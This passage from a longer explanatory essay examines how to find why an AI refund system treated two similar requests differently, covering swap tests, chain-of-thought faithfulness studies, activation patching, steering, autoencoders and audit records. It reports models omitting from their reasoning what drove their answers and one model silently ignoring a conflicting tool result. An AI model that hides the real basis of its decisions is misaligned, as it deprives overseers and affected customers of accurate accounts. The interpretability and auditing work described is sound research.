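It should be less confident if wording was one of many factors it tried. With 50 candidates, some would probably pass an ordinary 5% threshold by luck. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. This result would no longer pass. Arcuschin and colleagues apply the same correction.

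Suppose B is one of the 60 requests that the system approved only in fluent English. If chance flips are equally common in both directions and fluent wording never lowers the chance of approval, then all 30 flips in the other direction are due to chance, and so are about 30 of the 60 in B's direction. The probability that wording made the difference for B is therefore about one half.

Collecting more pairs doesn't help with this. If the retailer tested 10,000 requests and got a split of 600 to 300, the statistic would be 100 and the effect would be beyond reasonable doubt, but chance would still account for about half of the 600. If fluent wording hurts some requests, not all of the flips in the other direction are due to chance, and the probability for B is higher than one half, though the test doesn't show how much higher.

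The published figures for the grammatical errors imply that Gemma approved only the flawless version in roughly 150 cases and only the version with errors in roughly 70. On the same assumptions, the errors account for slightly more than half of the 150. Arcuschin and colleagues collected one response per version at a temperature of 0.7, so the dental hygienist's rejection could have been due to chance.

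Psychologists have had a similar argument about people. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack access to the processes behind their own judgments. Smith and Miller replied a year later that the evidence compared individuals' reports with effects measured across groups, and so couldn't establish what any particular person could access.

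How much one pair of cases can prove depends on how much the system's output varies between runs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy et al., 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, score 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project, three times each. The attributes varied independently, so the study could measure the weight of each without relying on the model's account of what mattered. Only 2.48% of the combinations got different scores on different runs. When scores are that consistent, a difference between two versions of one case is much less likely to be due to chance.

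### What newer models leave out

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that a model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer. According to Veldanda, Turpin and colleagues showed that year that models often based answers on stereotypes and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. In 2025, Karvonen and Marks found that gender and race affected models' hiring decisions, though the models did not cite either as a reason. The researchers had to choose the factors by hand, a step the automatic search removes.

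*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than models without such training, but far from perfect. It cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a planted hint acknowledged doing so less than 20% of the time.

More recent results suggest that how information reaches the model affects whether it appears in the reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. Each question came with a cue about the user's preferences, for instance that the user was a political conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the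 model had to infer the preference.

The researchers looked at the answers that followed the preference and counted how often the model wrote that it would tailor its answer to it. All 15 models wrote this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The researchers also calculated the share of all answers that followed the preference without such a statement. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap in this share between the tool and the user's message by at most 7 points.

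In the refund system, B's earlier refund would probably reach the model through an order lookup, as retrieved precedents would. The rough English is evident in the customer's message but not stated there, so the model has to infer it. Each suspected factor therefore has one of the two features that made models less likely to record an influence. The rates may not apply here, because a refund decision doesn't involve agreeing with a user's opinions. Only about half of the answers followed the cue, and some of those might have taken the same side without it.

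Rates of this kind also depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning with two methods and got faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. When Gema and colleagues repeated their scoring with a different judging model, the rates rose for every model tested, but the main comparisons held.

The system's stated reasons may be least reliable for close calls. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tend to be more uncertain, but found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. Close calls are also when a refused customer is most likely to find someone similar who was approved.

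### Do some people get worse explanations?

B's customer might also receive a shorter or vaguer explanation than another customer would for the same decision. Veldanda tested for such differences in 80 scenarios, using pairs of people who differed only in a demographic cue, such as a name. Five models explained the stated decision for both people, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda found statistically significant differences on all eight measures compared, including length, tone, hedging and reading difficulty.

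This result is weaker than it sounds. The test checked whether the typical absolute difference was above zero. Absolute differences can't be negative, so almost any variation between two texts would pass. Replacing one name with another from the same group might have changed the explanations just as much, but the study doesn't include that comparison. Priest's audit of complaints did include such a control, and rewrites in the same style led to decisions almost as far apart as rewrites in different styles.

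The directional comparisons are more informative, but only four of the 25 reached significance, and none of those concerned race. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, although this comparison used only eight scenarios.

Explanations can still be very unequal in individual cases. One model, Qwen3 32B, occasionally wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for another in the same scenario. Whatever the cause, the person who gets the shorter explanation has less to dispute. Instructing two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in style.

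The prompts supplied the decisions, so the experiment resembles a common arrangement in which one system makes the decision and a language model writes the letter explaining it. It doesn't measure how models explain their own decisions.

### How far stated reasons can help

Incomplete reasons can still carry information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much by having 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, decide cases such as whether a patient has heart disease and explain each decision. Five other models then predicted what the first model would decide in a second case that differed in one or two details. They made this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

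(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

This is close to what is needed to compare two cases, since the second case usually came from the same real data as the first. If the model's reason for refusing B helps someone predict that it would approve A, the reason contains some information about the difference. But for each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

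Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers take this small drop as evidence of privileged access, which Karvonen and colleagues didn't find. The outside models in Karvonen's experiment, unlike those in Mayne's, had trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour, so the two results don't contradict each other. In practice, an outside model's guess at why the system refused B would be nearly as informative as the system's own explanation.

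Writing out reasoning may also make decisions more consistent, even when the reasoning is incomplete. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared verdicts on versions of the same moral case that differed in demographic details. When GPT-5.5 reasoned first, the share of cases with inconsistent verdicts fell from 20% to 10%, though the sample was small. In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3–5%, compared with the 6–12% Karvonen and Marks had found, and attribute the difference partly to chain of thought.

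Stated reasoning is most useful when the model can't do the task without it. Suppose the refund policy allows 30 days and the model has to work out how long B's customer had the headphones. If it writes that 3 March to 24 March is 31 days and then refuses, the mistake is visible and very likely caused the refusal. An investigator can check by correcting the figure to 21 days and letting the model continue from that point several times. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a similar test, which replaces a statement with its opposite to see whether the answer stays the same. Neither test works on a reason the model wrote after it had decided.

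However, many refund decisions don't need calculation, and a model could probably make them immediately. Gema and colleagues accept that their results might differ for tasks that require step-by-step reasoning. Even for those tasks, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model needs to reach an answer may not include everything it used.

The dental hygienist's loan shows how reasoning can be a real cause of a decision and still fail to explain a difference between two cases. If someone had deleted the sentence about the low credit score from Gemma's reasoning, Gemma might well have approved the loan. But the score was the same in both versions, so it can't explain why only one was approved. The grammatical errors may have affected the decision by making Gemma more likely to write that sentence.

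For A and B, the retailer should therefore compare the two chains of thought for facts that the cases share but the model describes differently. If the model calls three weeks of use normal for A and considerable wear for B, the retailer shouldn't give wear as the reason for the different treatment. Running each request several more times would show whether the description depends on the customer or varies from run to run.

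## Can the reason be read from the model's internal activations?

If B's rough English made a refusal more likely, it did so by changing the model's activations, whether or not the chain of thought mentions it. An investigator who can record the activations could look for the cause there. The activations from a single request are hard to interpret because most of them represent things unrelated to the dispute, such as grammar, headphones and the format of the answer. Comparing two similar requests is easier, because much of this material is the same in both and largely cancels out when the investigator subtracts A's activations from B's.

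The model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Each list depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the two prompts open with the same instructions, their activations are identical until the first token that differs. By the last token before the decision, the activations can reflect anything in the prompt. Subtracting one run's activations from the other's at each layer shows where the two runs diverge and by how much, but not which differences affected the decision.

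### Copying part of one run into the other

Researchers test this with activation patching, which copies some of the activations from one run into another. Following the procedure in *For What Reason?* (2026), an investigator would:

1. run A and save its activations
2. run B and record the gap between its scores for "approve" and "refuse"
3. run B again, but replace the activations for one token at one layer with A's, and let the model compute the rest
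4. measure how far the gap moved towards A's, then repeat with other tokens and layers.

Suppose the gap is 1.5 for A and −1.0 for B, so at temperature zero the system approves A and refuses B. Copying A's activations for the line about earlier refunds raises B's gap to 0.8, which reverses the refusal. Copying those for the customer's message raises it only to −0.7. The share of the difference that each copy makes up is

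(gap after copying − B's gap) / (A's gap − B's gap)

which is 1.8 / 2.5 = 72% for the refund line and 0.3 / 2.5 = 12% for the message. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the score gap as a measure. An investigator who recorded only whether the decision changed would have missed the smaller effect of the message.

In this example, editing the refund line in the prompt would have been simpler. But patching can help where a swap test can't, when the text is the same in both cases. Suppose both prompts say "used for three weeks" after the customer's message. Swapping identical words changes nothing, but the activations for those words may differ because they also depend on the message before them. If copying A's activations for "three weeks" into B's run reverses the refusal, something earlier in B's prompt must have changed how the model processed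 those words. The retailer could then test whether the rough English was responsible.

Real requests rarely match token for token. If B's message is longer than A's, many of its tokens have no counterpart in A. The investigator can instead copy activations for text that both prompts share, such as the closing instruction to decide the request. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), which studies verdicts on whether the writer of a text was in the wrong, includes a test that patches only the question's tokens. The investigator can also compare B with a matched version of itself that has a clean refund history. Once the model starts to reason differently in the two cases, the texts no longer match, so the investigator has to stop before that point or give both runs the same reasoning.

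Copying activations can also change the decision without revealing the cause. The activations at the last layer and last token completely determine the scores, so copying them from A's run into B's always produces A's decision, whether the cause was the earlier refund, the rough English or the order number. Copying activations from earlier layers, or copying fewer of them, is more informative.

Testing every layer at every token would also take 48,000 runs for a model with 48 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) shortens the search by copying blocks of eight or nine layers together. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* warns that copying several layers at once can make a location look more important than it is.

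### Three meanings of "represented"

People who study activations often say that a model "represents" something, such as a customer's fluency. They may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own test: that someone can decode the fluency from the activations, that the decision depends on it, or that it corresponds to a feature people can name.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from a model's activations. The retailer could label thousands of messages as fluent or rough and train a probe on the model's activations for them. If the probe does well on new messages, information about fluency can be decoded from the activations, but this doesn't show that the refund decision depends on it.

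Models probably compute many things about people that their task doesn't require. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it read English essays by people with nine different native languages. Another model described Qwen's activations in words. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen named the writer's native language more accurately from those descriptions than from the essay itself. A model that decides refunds might likewise compute the first language of B's customer without being able to report it reliably, and without using it in the decision.

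Steering tests whether a decision can depend on a particular property of the input, such as how fluently a message is written. The investigator averages the activations for many roughly written messages, subtracts the average for fluent ones, and adds the resulting direction to the activations while the model processes A. If A's chance of approval falls, the model can use whatever that direction represents. This doesn't show that the model used it when it refused B, because the investigator chooses how strongly to steer.

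A sparse autoencoder can test whether activations correspond to nameable features. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation h from a large dictionary of fixed directions, using only a few at a time:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and z is its strength, which is zero for most features in any given activation. A person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and gives it a name, such as "informal English". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that training rewards only accurate rebuilding of the activation, so the features are not guaranteed to be readable. A name can also describe something that often occurs alongside what the feature does, rather than what it does.

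Well-named features may contribute little to a decision. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes copying five features, at their normal strength, from one prompt's run into another's to change which verb the model preferred. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this worked in 0–9% of cases on average, depending on how the experimenters chose the features. Copying more features might have worked better, but a complaints officer would find a short list of names most useful.

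### Equal approvals with different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary preprint from May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann applied steering and sparse autoencoders to mortgage decisions by Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 48 layers. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan and location, but one had a name associated with Black people and the other a name associated with White people. The software chose whichever of "approve" and "deny" had the higher score, so the decisions involved no randomness.

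The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. It made different decisions in 22 pairs, approving only the application with the White-associated name in 12 and only the one with the Black-associated name in 10. This is no evidence of an average bias. But because the decisions involved no random draw, the name presumably changed the outcome in those 22 pairs, and the refused applicants would have had the same kind of complaint as B's customer. The study traces average differences inside the model but doesn't trace the causes of these 22 decisions.

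Tripathy and Buckmann took the difference between the last-token activations in each pair and averaged these differences. The length of the average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and suppresses it just before deciding. The raw lengths may exaggerate both effects. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked, so much of its growth may reflect growth in the activations overall. Models of this type also rescale their activations before computing the final scores, which might explain some of the fall.

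They then used steering to see whether the difference could affect decisions. From a random 100 pairs, they took the 32 applications with White-associated names that the model had approved, and added a multiple of the average difference to the activations:

h′ = h + α × (average for Black-associated names − average for White-associated names)

At layers 18 to 24, setting α to 40 turned nearly all the approvals into denials. The same method did little in the earliest and latest layers. Adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed every approval with α at only 10, which suggests that the late difference is more than noise. But that difference is itself larger, so the lower α may not mean a smaller change to the activations.

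An α of 1 would correspond to the average difference that changing the name makes. The paired applications already differed by about that much, and the model still gave the same decision in 1,478 of the 1,500 pairs. The steering experiment therefore shows that a greatly amplified difference can reverse a mortgage decision, but not that the ordinary difference decided any of the model's decisions.

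Pushing in the opposite direction had much less effect. When Tripathy and Buckmann pushed denied applications with Black-associated names towards the White average, few became approvals. They interpret this as a directional bias that approval rates can't reveal. However, denied applications with White-associated names also hardly changed when pushed towards the Black average, so approvals may just be easier to overturn than denials. In Qwen2.5 14B, the asymmetry was reversed, and steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering gave unreliable results, apparently because it disrupted the model's ability to answer at all.

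As a control, they built directions from pairs of names associated with the same race. These reversed far fewer approvals, which is some evidence that race mattered, not just any change of name. But the same-race differences were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number changed the activations less. Random directions of the same length as the racial one would have been a stricter comparison.

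Finally, Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for features that represented race. The features that differed most between paired applications had no apparent connection with race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the dictionaries, with about 16,000 entries each, may have been too small to isolate it. The only label for the direction that reversed the approvals was the one they gave it when they chose the pairs. A direction found by subtracting A's activations from B's would be even harder to label, because it would include every difference between the two requests, even the customers' names.

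### Removing a difference instead of amplifying it

An edit to a model's activations is better evidence about actual decisions when it removes a difference of ordinary size. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports such an edit for hiring decisions. Models decided which applicants to interview, given realistic details about the employer and explicit instructions not to discriminate. Before the edit, interview rates in four open models differed by up to 11 percentage points despite these instructions, in favour of Black and female applicants.

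They found a direction for race and another for gender from the average activations for each group, then moved every applicant to the midpoint along each direction. For one direction u of length 1, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v is the activation, v·u is its position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two group averages. This leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token at every layer, and the gaps fell to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 in all of them. It also worked when an applicant's race was suggested only by a college affiliation, although the directions came from a separate set of simple invented scenarios.

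This suggests that information along those directions contributed to the average gaps. For B, the retailer could set the model's fluency direction to the midpoint, leave the earlier refund unchanged, and run the request many times. If B's approval rate rose from 20% to 50%, that would be good evidence that fluency, or something closely tied to it, had counted against B. The customer's message would keep the same words, so the edit would not lose any detail about the fault. But rough messages may tend to be shorter or angrier, and a direction found from averages could include those traits too.

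Edits can also damage the model. The midpoint edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. A cruder edit, which set the position along the direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. The retailer would have to check that the edited model still decides other refund requests sensibly, because a reversed refusal might only mean that the edit broke the model.

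### Tracing a single answer

Some researchers have traced individual answers through a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* recounts a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This meets a high standard because the researchers could name the intermediate step and, by changing it, change the answer as expected.

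The graph also took a lot of human work for a single prompt. Its features came from a substitute model that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts. The check on the original model makes it less likely that the substitute works differently, but doesn't rule it out. The answer about a capital city also depends on one clear intermediate fact, whereas a refusal of B's refund might depend on many small considerations.

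A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

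In one case, researchers gave Claude a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this, showing that both numbers influenced the answer but 491 had more weight. A refund system could make a similar choice if it judged B from the message and then gave too little weight to the order lookup.

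In another case, an early version of Claude answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Tracing the behavior to training data helps explain why the model reacts to a cue in the prompt as it does.

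The descriptions are often wrong in their details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they contained many false claims about the text the model had just read, and advise users to look for themes that recur across several tokens. In a test with a rhyming poem, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and used the result to steer the model. The rhyme changed only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

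According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the problem is more basic than occasional errors, because descriptions are trained only to be good enough to rebuild the activation. Suppose the description for B is "non-native speaker, possible fraud". It may rebuild the activation well because the first half is right, even if the second half is invented. And even if the activation contains both pieces of information, the model may not have used either to refuse B.

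Such tools have done poorly when tested specifically on causes. Karvonen and colleagues, who edited prompts to find out what changes a model's behaviour, also tested whether reading activations helps predict the result of an edit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and let it consult natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The written descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behaviour, but described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Three of the four authors had helped develop natural language autoencoders, so hostility to the tool or inexperience with it is unlikely to explain the negative result.

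In a narrower test, Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen gave a wrong answer, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed. A judging model then read an autoencoder's description of Qwen's activation at the last mark and tried to tell whether the mark had caused the mistake. The judge's accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training, but neither longer training nor a better design raised it further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

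If that is right, the activations from B's run alone may not be enough to show whether a clean refund history would have led to approval, however well someone translates them. Patching is better suited to this question because the investigator changes the activations and observes the outcome. Karvonen and colleagues left patching and steering out of their comparison because both come close to running the experiment itself.

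Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see their tool mainly as a way to find hypotheses, which other methods then test. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Opus could guess the causes in all of the published case studies from a description of the behaviour alone. Each of their own investigations ran 5 to 15 edited versions of a prompt and cost about $1–2. So if the retailer already suspects that the earlier refund or the rough English caused the difference, it should probably test this by editing the prompt before it looks inside the model.

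Describing the difference between two activations might suit two-case questions better than describing one activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations for single words, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had an autoencoder describe the result. The description contained the expected word ("queen" in this example) 80–87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted word. They also described differences between a model and retrained versions of it. The retailer could try the same with B's activations minus A's, but two refund requests differ in many more ways than two words do, and a good description of the difference would still have to pass a causal test.

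### Who can look inside

All of these methods require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the help of someone who has them. The mortgage study used open models, whose weights anyone can download. Karvonen and Marks also measured bias in commercial models, and found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. But they applied the internal edits only to open models. Anthropic's researchers could examine Claude Opus 4.6 because it is their company's model.

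If the retailer runs an open model on its own servers, it can record activations, patch them and use the autoencoders Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released for several open models. Saving every request's activations would be expensive, but the retailer can usually recompute them later. If it instead buys access to a commercial model, it normally receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities. It would have to ask the provider to investigate, and B's customer would have to rely on the provider's account.

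Studying an open model would be a poor substitute for studying the commercial one. Gemma and Qwen both approved mortgages at nearly equal rates for the two groups of names, yet they responded to steering in opposite ways and at different layers. Even if an open model approved A and refused B, as the commercial one did, it might have done so for a different reason.

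## What must be recorded when the decision is made?

A retailer that buys access to a commercial model can't examine the model's activations, but it can choose what its own software stores at the time of each decision. Researchers in the 1970s faced a similar choice with programs that were much easier to inspect than a language model.

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules based on specialists' knowledge. When a doctor asked how it had reached a conclusion, MYCIN could list the rules it had applied, translated into English. Doctors could have compared these traces to find out why two patients received different advice. A rule that had applied to only one patient would have appeared only in that patient's trace, and it would have been a real cause of the advice.

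The trace didn't show why anyone should follow the rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that soon after joining the project in 1975, he wrote an essay on why one simple rule, about the antibiotic tetracycline and patients under seven, was so hard to understand. Doctors avoid giving tetracycline to young children because it can permanently stain their developing teeth, but the rule didn't mention teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example, a rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. They reinforce each other against some serious infections, but the designers left this out because they had written the rule for efficiency.

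Translating the rules better would not have helped. Swartout pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers need the knowledge that justifies a program only while they are writing it, so the code doesn't include it. His system, XPLAIN, generated the medical program automatically from facts and general principles, so it could justify a piece of code by going back to the principles that had produced it.

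In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of such justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993, he called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but don't prove that it is right.

If the retailer's system applied a written rule about earlier refunds, a trace would explain why it refused B and approved A, but not why an earlier refund should count against anyone. A language model has no such rule to trace, so the retailer has to store enough information for someone to find the cause by experiment.

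### A decision record for request B

A decision record is what the retailer stores about one decision so that someone can examine it later. This is an invented one for B:

| Field | Entry for B | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled prompt | All 1,600 tokens, exactly as the model received them | What did the model read? | A reliable test of whether the wording mattered |
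| Retrieved items | Refund policy, version 7; three past cases, two marked "refused" | Did A and B get the same policy and precedents? | An outdated policy looks like a judgment about B |
| Memory | A summary of B's chat about the earlier refund | Did anything carry over from earlier exchanges? | An old remark can affect the decision unnoticed |
| Model and software version | The model's dated version, the server region and the build number of the retailer's software | Did the same system decide both requests? | An update between A and B goes unnoticed |
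| Sampling settings and seed | Temperature 1, top-p 95%, seed 48213 | What part could chance have played? | Nobody can tell whether there was a random draw |
| Scores of the alternatives | "Refuse" 97%, "approve" 3% | How close was the final choice? | A near-tie looks like a certainty |
| Tool results | Order lookup at 14:07: one purchase, one earlier refund | What did the database return at that moment? | Staff assume that the model saw today's data |
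| Answer, parsing and fallbacks | The full 400-token answer, accepted on the second attempt | Did the model refuse, or did the software? | A failed format check looks like a refusal |
| Human changes | None | Did an employee alter the decision? | Staff blame the model for a person's choice, or the reverse |

The software should store the assembled prompt, because a template and the customer's message may not be enough to rebuild it. Templates change, and software may shorten a long message or correct its spelling before sending it to the model. If the retailer's database kept only a corrected copy of B's message, it would lack the rough English that an investigator may need to test.

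The record should also include the retrieved cases as they appeared in the prompt. If a manager later overturns one of the two refusals shown with B's request, the archive will list that case as approved, and an investigator who looks it up will reconstruct the wrong prompt. Yao and colleagues found that the decisions shown for precedents can reverse the model's decision in a close case.

The scores can mislead if the model reasons before deciding. In B's record, "refuse" has a 97% probability, but only after the model has written several sentences about considerable wear. Storing the most likely alternatives for every token would show where the reasoning could easily have gone differently.

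Recording the random seed adds little, because the stored answer already contains the result of every random draw. Some providers also don't let customers set a seed, and server load can change the model's arithmetic even when the seed is fixed.

To compare the two cases, an investigator would line up B's record with A's and run swap tests on the fields that differ.

This comparison also requires a full record of A. A's customer got the money and has no reason to complain, so nobody will flag its record as worth keeping. A retailer that stores full records only for refusals will have no full record of A to compare with B.

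### Logs and evidence

Most software already keeps logs, but mainly to help programmers find faults. A typical log line for B might contain a time, an order number, the word "refused" and how long the decision took. An engineer could use it to confirm that the service was running, but it would not help B's customer.

Code that writes such logs can fall well short of its purpose. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) presents a design for an audit trail that should record why an AI agent acted, as well as what it did. The sample code, which is only a short illustration, stores the time, the session, the name of the action, its phase and any error. A programmer who copied it would have no record of the prompt.

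*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes logs from evidence. Programmers decide what to write in a log, often as free text, and nothing guarantees that the log is complete or unaltered. Evidence is for an auditor who may arrive years later and see only part of the material. Tallam therefore requires every record to have the same fields, cover the whole decision, and make sense without the others. Any later alteration must also be detectable.

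The record must also distinguish a missing entry from an entry of "none". If B's list of precedents is empty, the search may have found no similar cases, or the software may have failed to save the ones it found. An investigator who wrongly assumed that the search found none would rerun B's request without precedents. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, even correctly decided precedents lowered approval compared with showing none, so the rerun could make B's chances look better than they were.

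### Recent proposals

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for holding an agent's operators to account. Applied to the refund system, they are:

- **Action recoverability:** the record contains what the system did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** the record includes retries, fallbacks and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** someone can work out from the record whether the system followed the retailer's rules.
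- **Responsibility attribution:** the record shows which people and programs contributed to the decision.
- **Evidence integrity:** changes to the record are detectable.

The retry in B's record shows why the second condition matters. The software accepted the model's second answer because the first had failed a format check. If the first answer was an approval with a missing bracket, B's customer lost the refund because of a formatting error, and a record of only the final answer would not show this.

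Nian and colleagues also prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field needed to check compliance with a rule, nobody can determine compliance from the record, however many other events it contains. Suppose the retailer's policy is that an employee must approve any refusal based on an earlier refund. Without a field for employee approval, an auditor with a million detailed records couldn't tell whether the system had followed the policy in any of them.

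But this framework only covers rules that a program can check mechanically, such as "an employee must approve." It doesn't cover "don't hold rough English against a customer," because no field in the record shows whether a customer's English affected the model's decision. The refund system could therefore meet all five conditions and still leave B's question unanswered.

Tallam's design has a similar limit. One component decides whether an agent may take an action, and four others enforce the decision through the company's network, identity, device and data controls. Together they produce a record that includes the chain of people and programs that delegated the authority, the policy clauses applied, and whether each control worked. The policy always gives the same decision for the same inputs, so the clauses explain the decision. For B, however, this record would show only that the system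 had the authority to refuse a refund. Tallam says the design governs an agent's actions, not the model's behaviour.

The EU already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems. International guidance on agents published in 2026 calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls and outputs, along with the plans an agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. That influence is hard to record because software can log which past cases the model received but can't observe how they affected the decision. The developer would have to ask the model, whose answer might be incomplete, or measure the influence by rerunning the request without those cases.

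Recording doesn't have to slow a system down much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record of it. The program added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

It is much harder to make up for records that nobody kept. Nian and colleagues also describe a method for text written by several AI agents. As each agent writes, the method slightly shifts its word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key, so an auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods.

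The refund system would have needed this pattern in place before it wrote to B's customer. Even then, the auditor would learn only which program wrote the refusal, not why. All of this evidence comes from tools the researchers developed themselves, and they have not yet tried a complete audit of a single deployed system.

### A test with six questions

*Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) tested whether a decision record is more useful to an auditor than an ordinary log. Brain API is a proposed system that chooses between several ways of carrying out a request and stores the reasons for its choice. The ordinary log came from the usual method of checking changes in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. That method receives one proposed change, accepts or rejects it, and logs the result.

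Chernov asked six questions of each type of record:

| Question | Decision record | Ordinary log |
|---|---|---|
| Was the request admitted? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did the system choose? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was an acceptable alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor derive the decision again from the record? | Yes | No |

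The decision record contained enough information to answer all six questions, but the log contained enough for only two. However, Chernov designed the system and chose the questions, and the test covered only ten decisions. Two of the questions concern alternatives, which the Kubernetes check never receives. As Chernov acknowledges, the log failed because of what it contains.

The record also had gaps despite its perfect score. By Chernov's own definition, a decision record should have seven parts: the request, the policy versions, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options with reasons, and the evidence for the final ranking. In a published example from the test, three of these were complete, three were partial, and the circumstances were missing. The record still scored six out of six because none of the questions required the missing information.

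The last question is a weaker test than its wording suggests. Chernov derived each decision again by checking that the system had chosen the highest-ranked option among those that passed the rules. The check succeeded for all ten decisions, which shows that the stored choices agree with the stored scores. It would still have succeeded if a score had been wrong.

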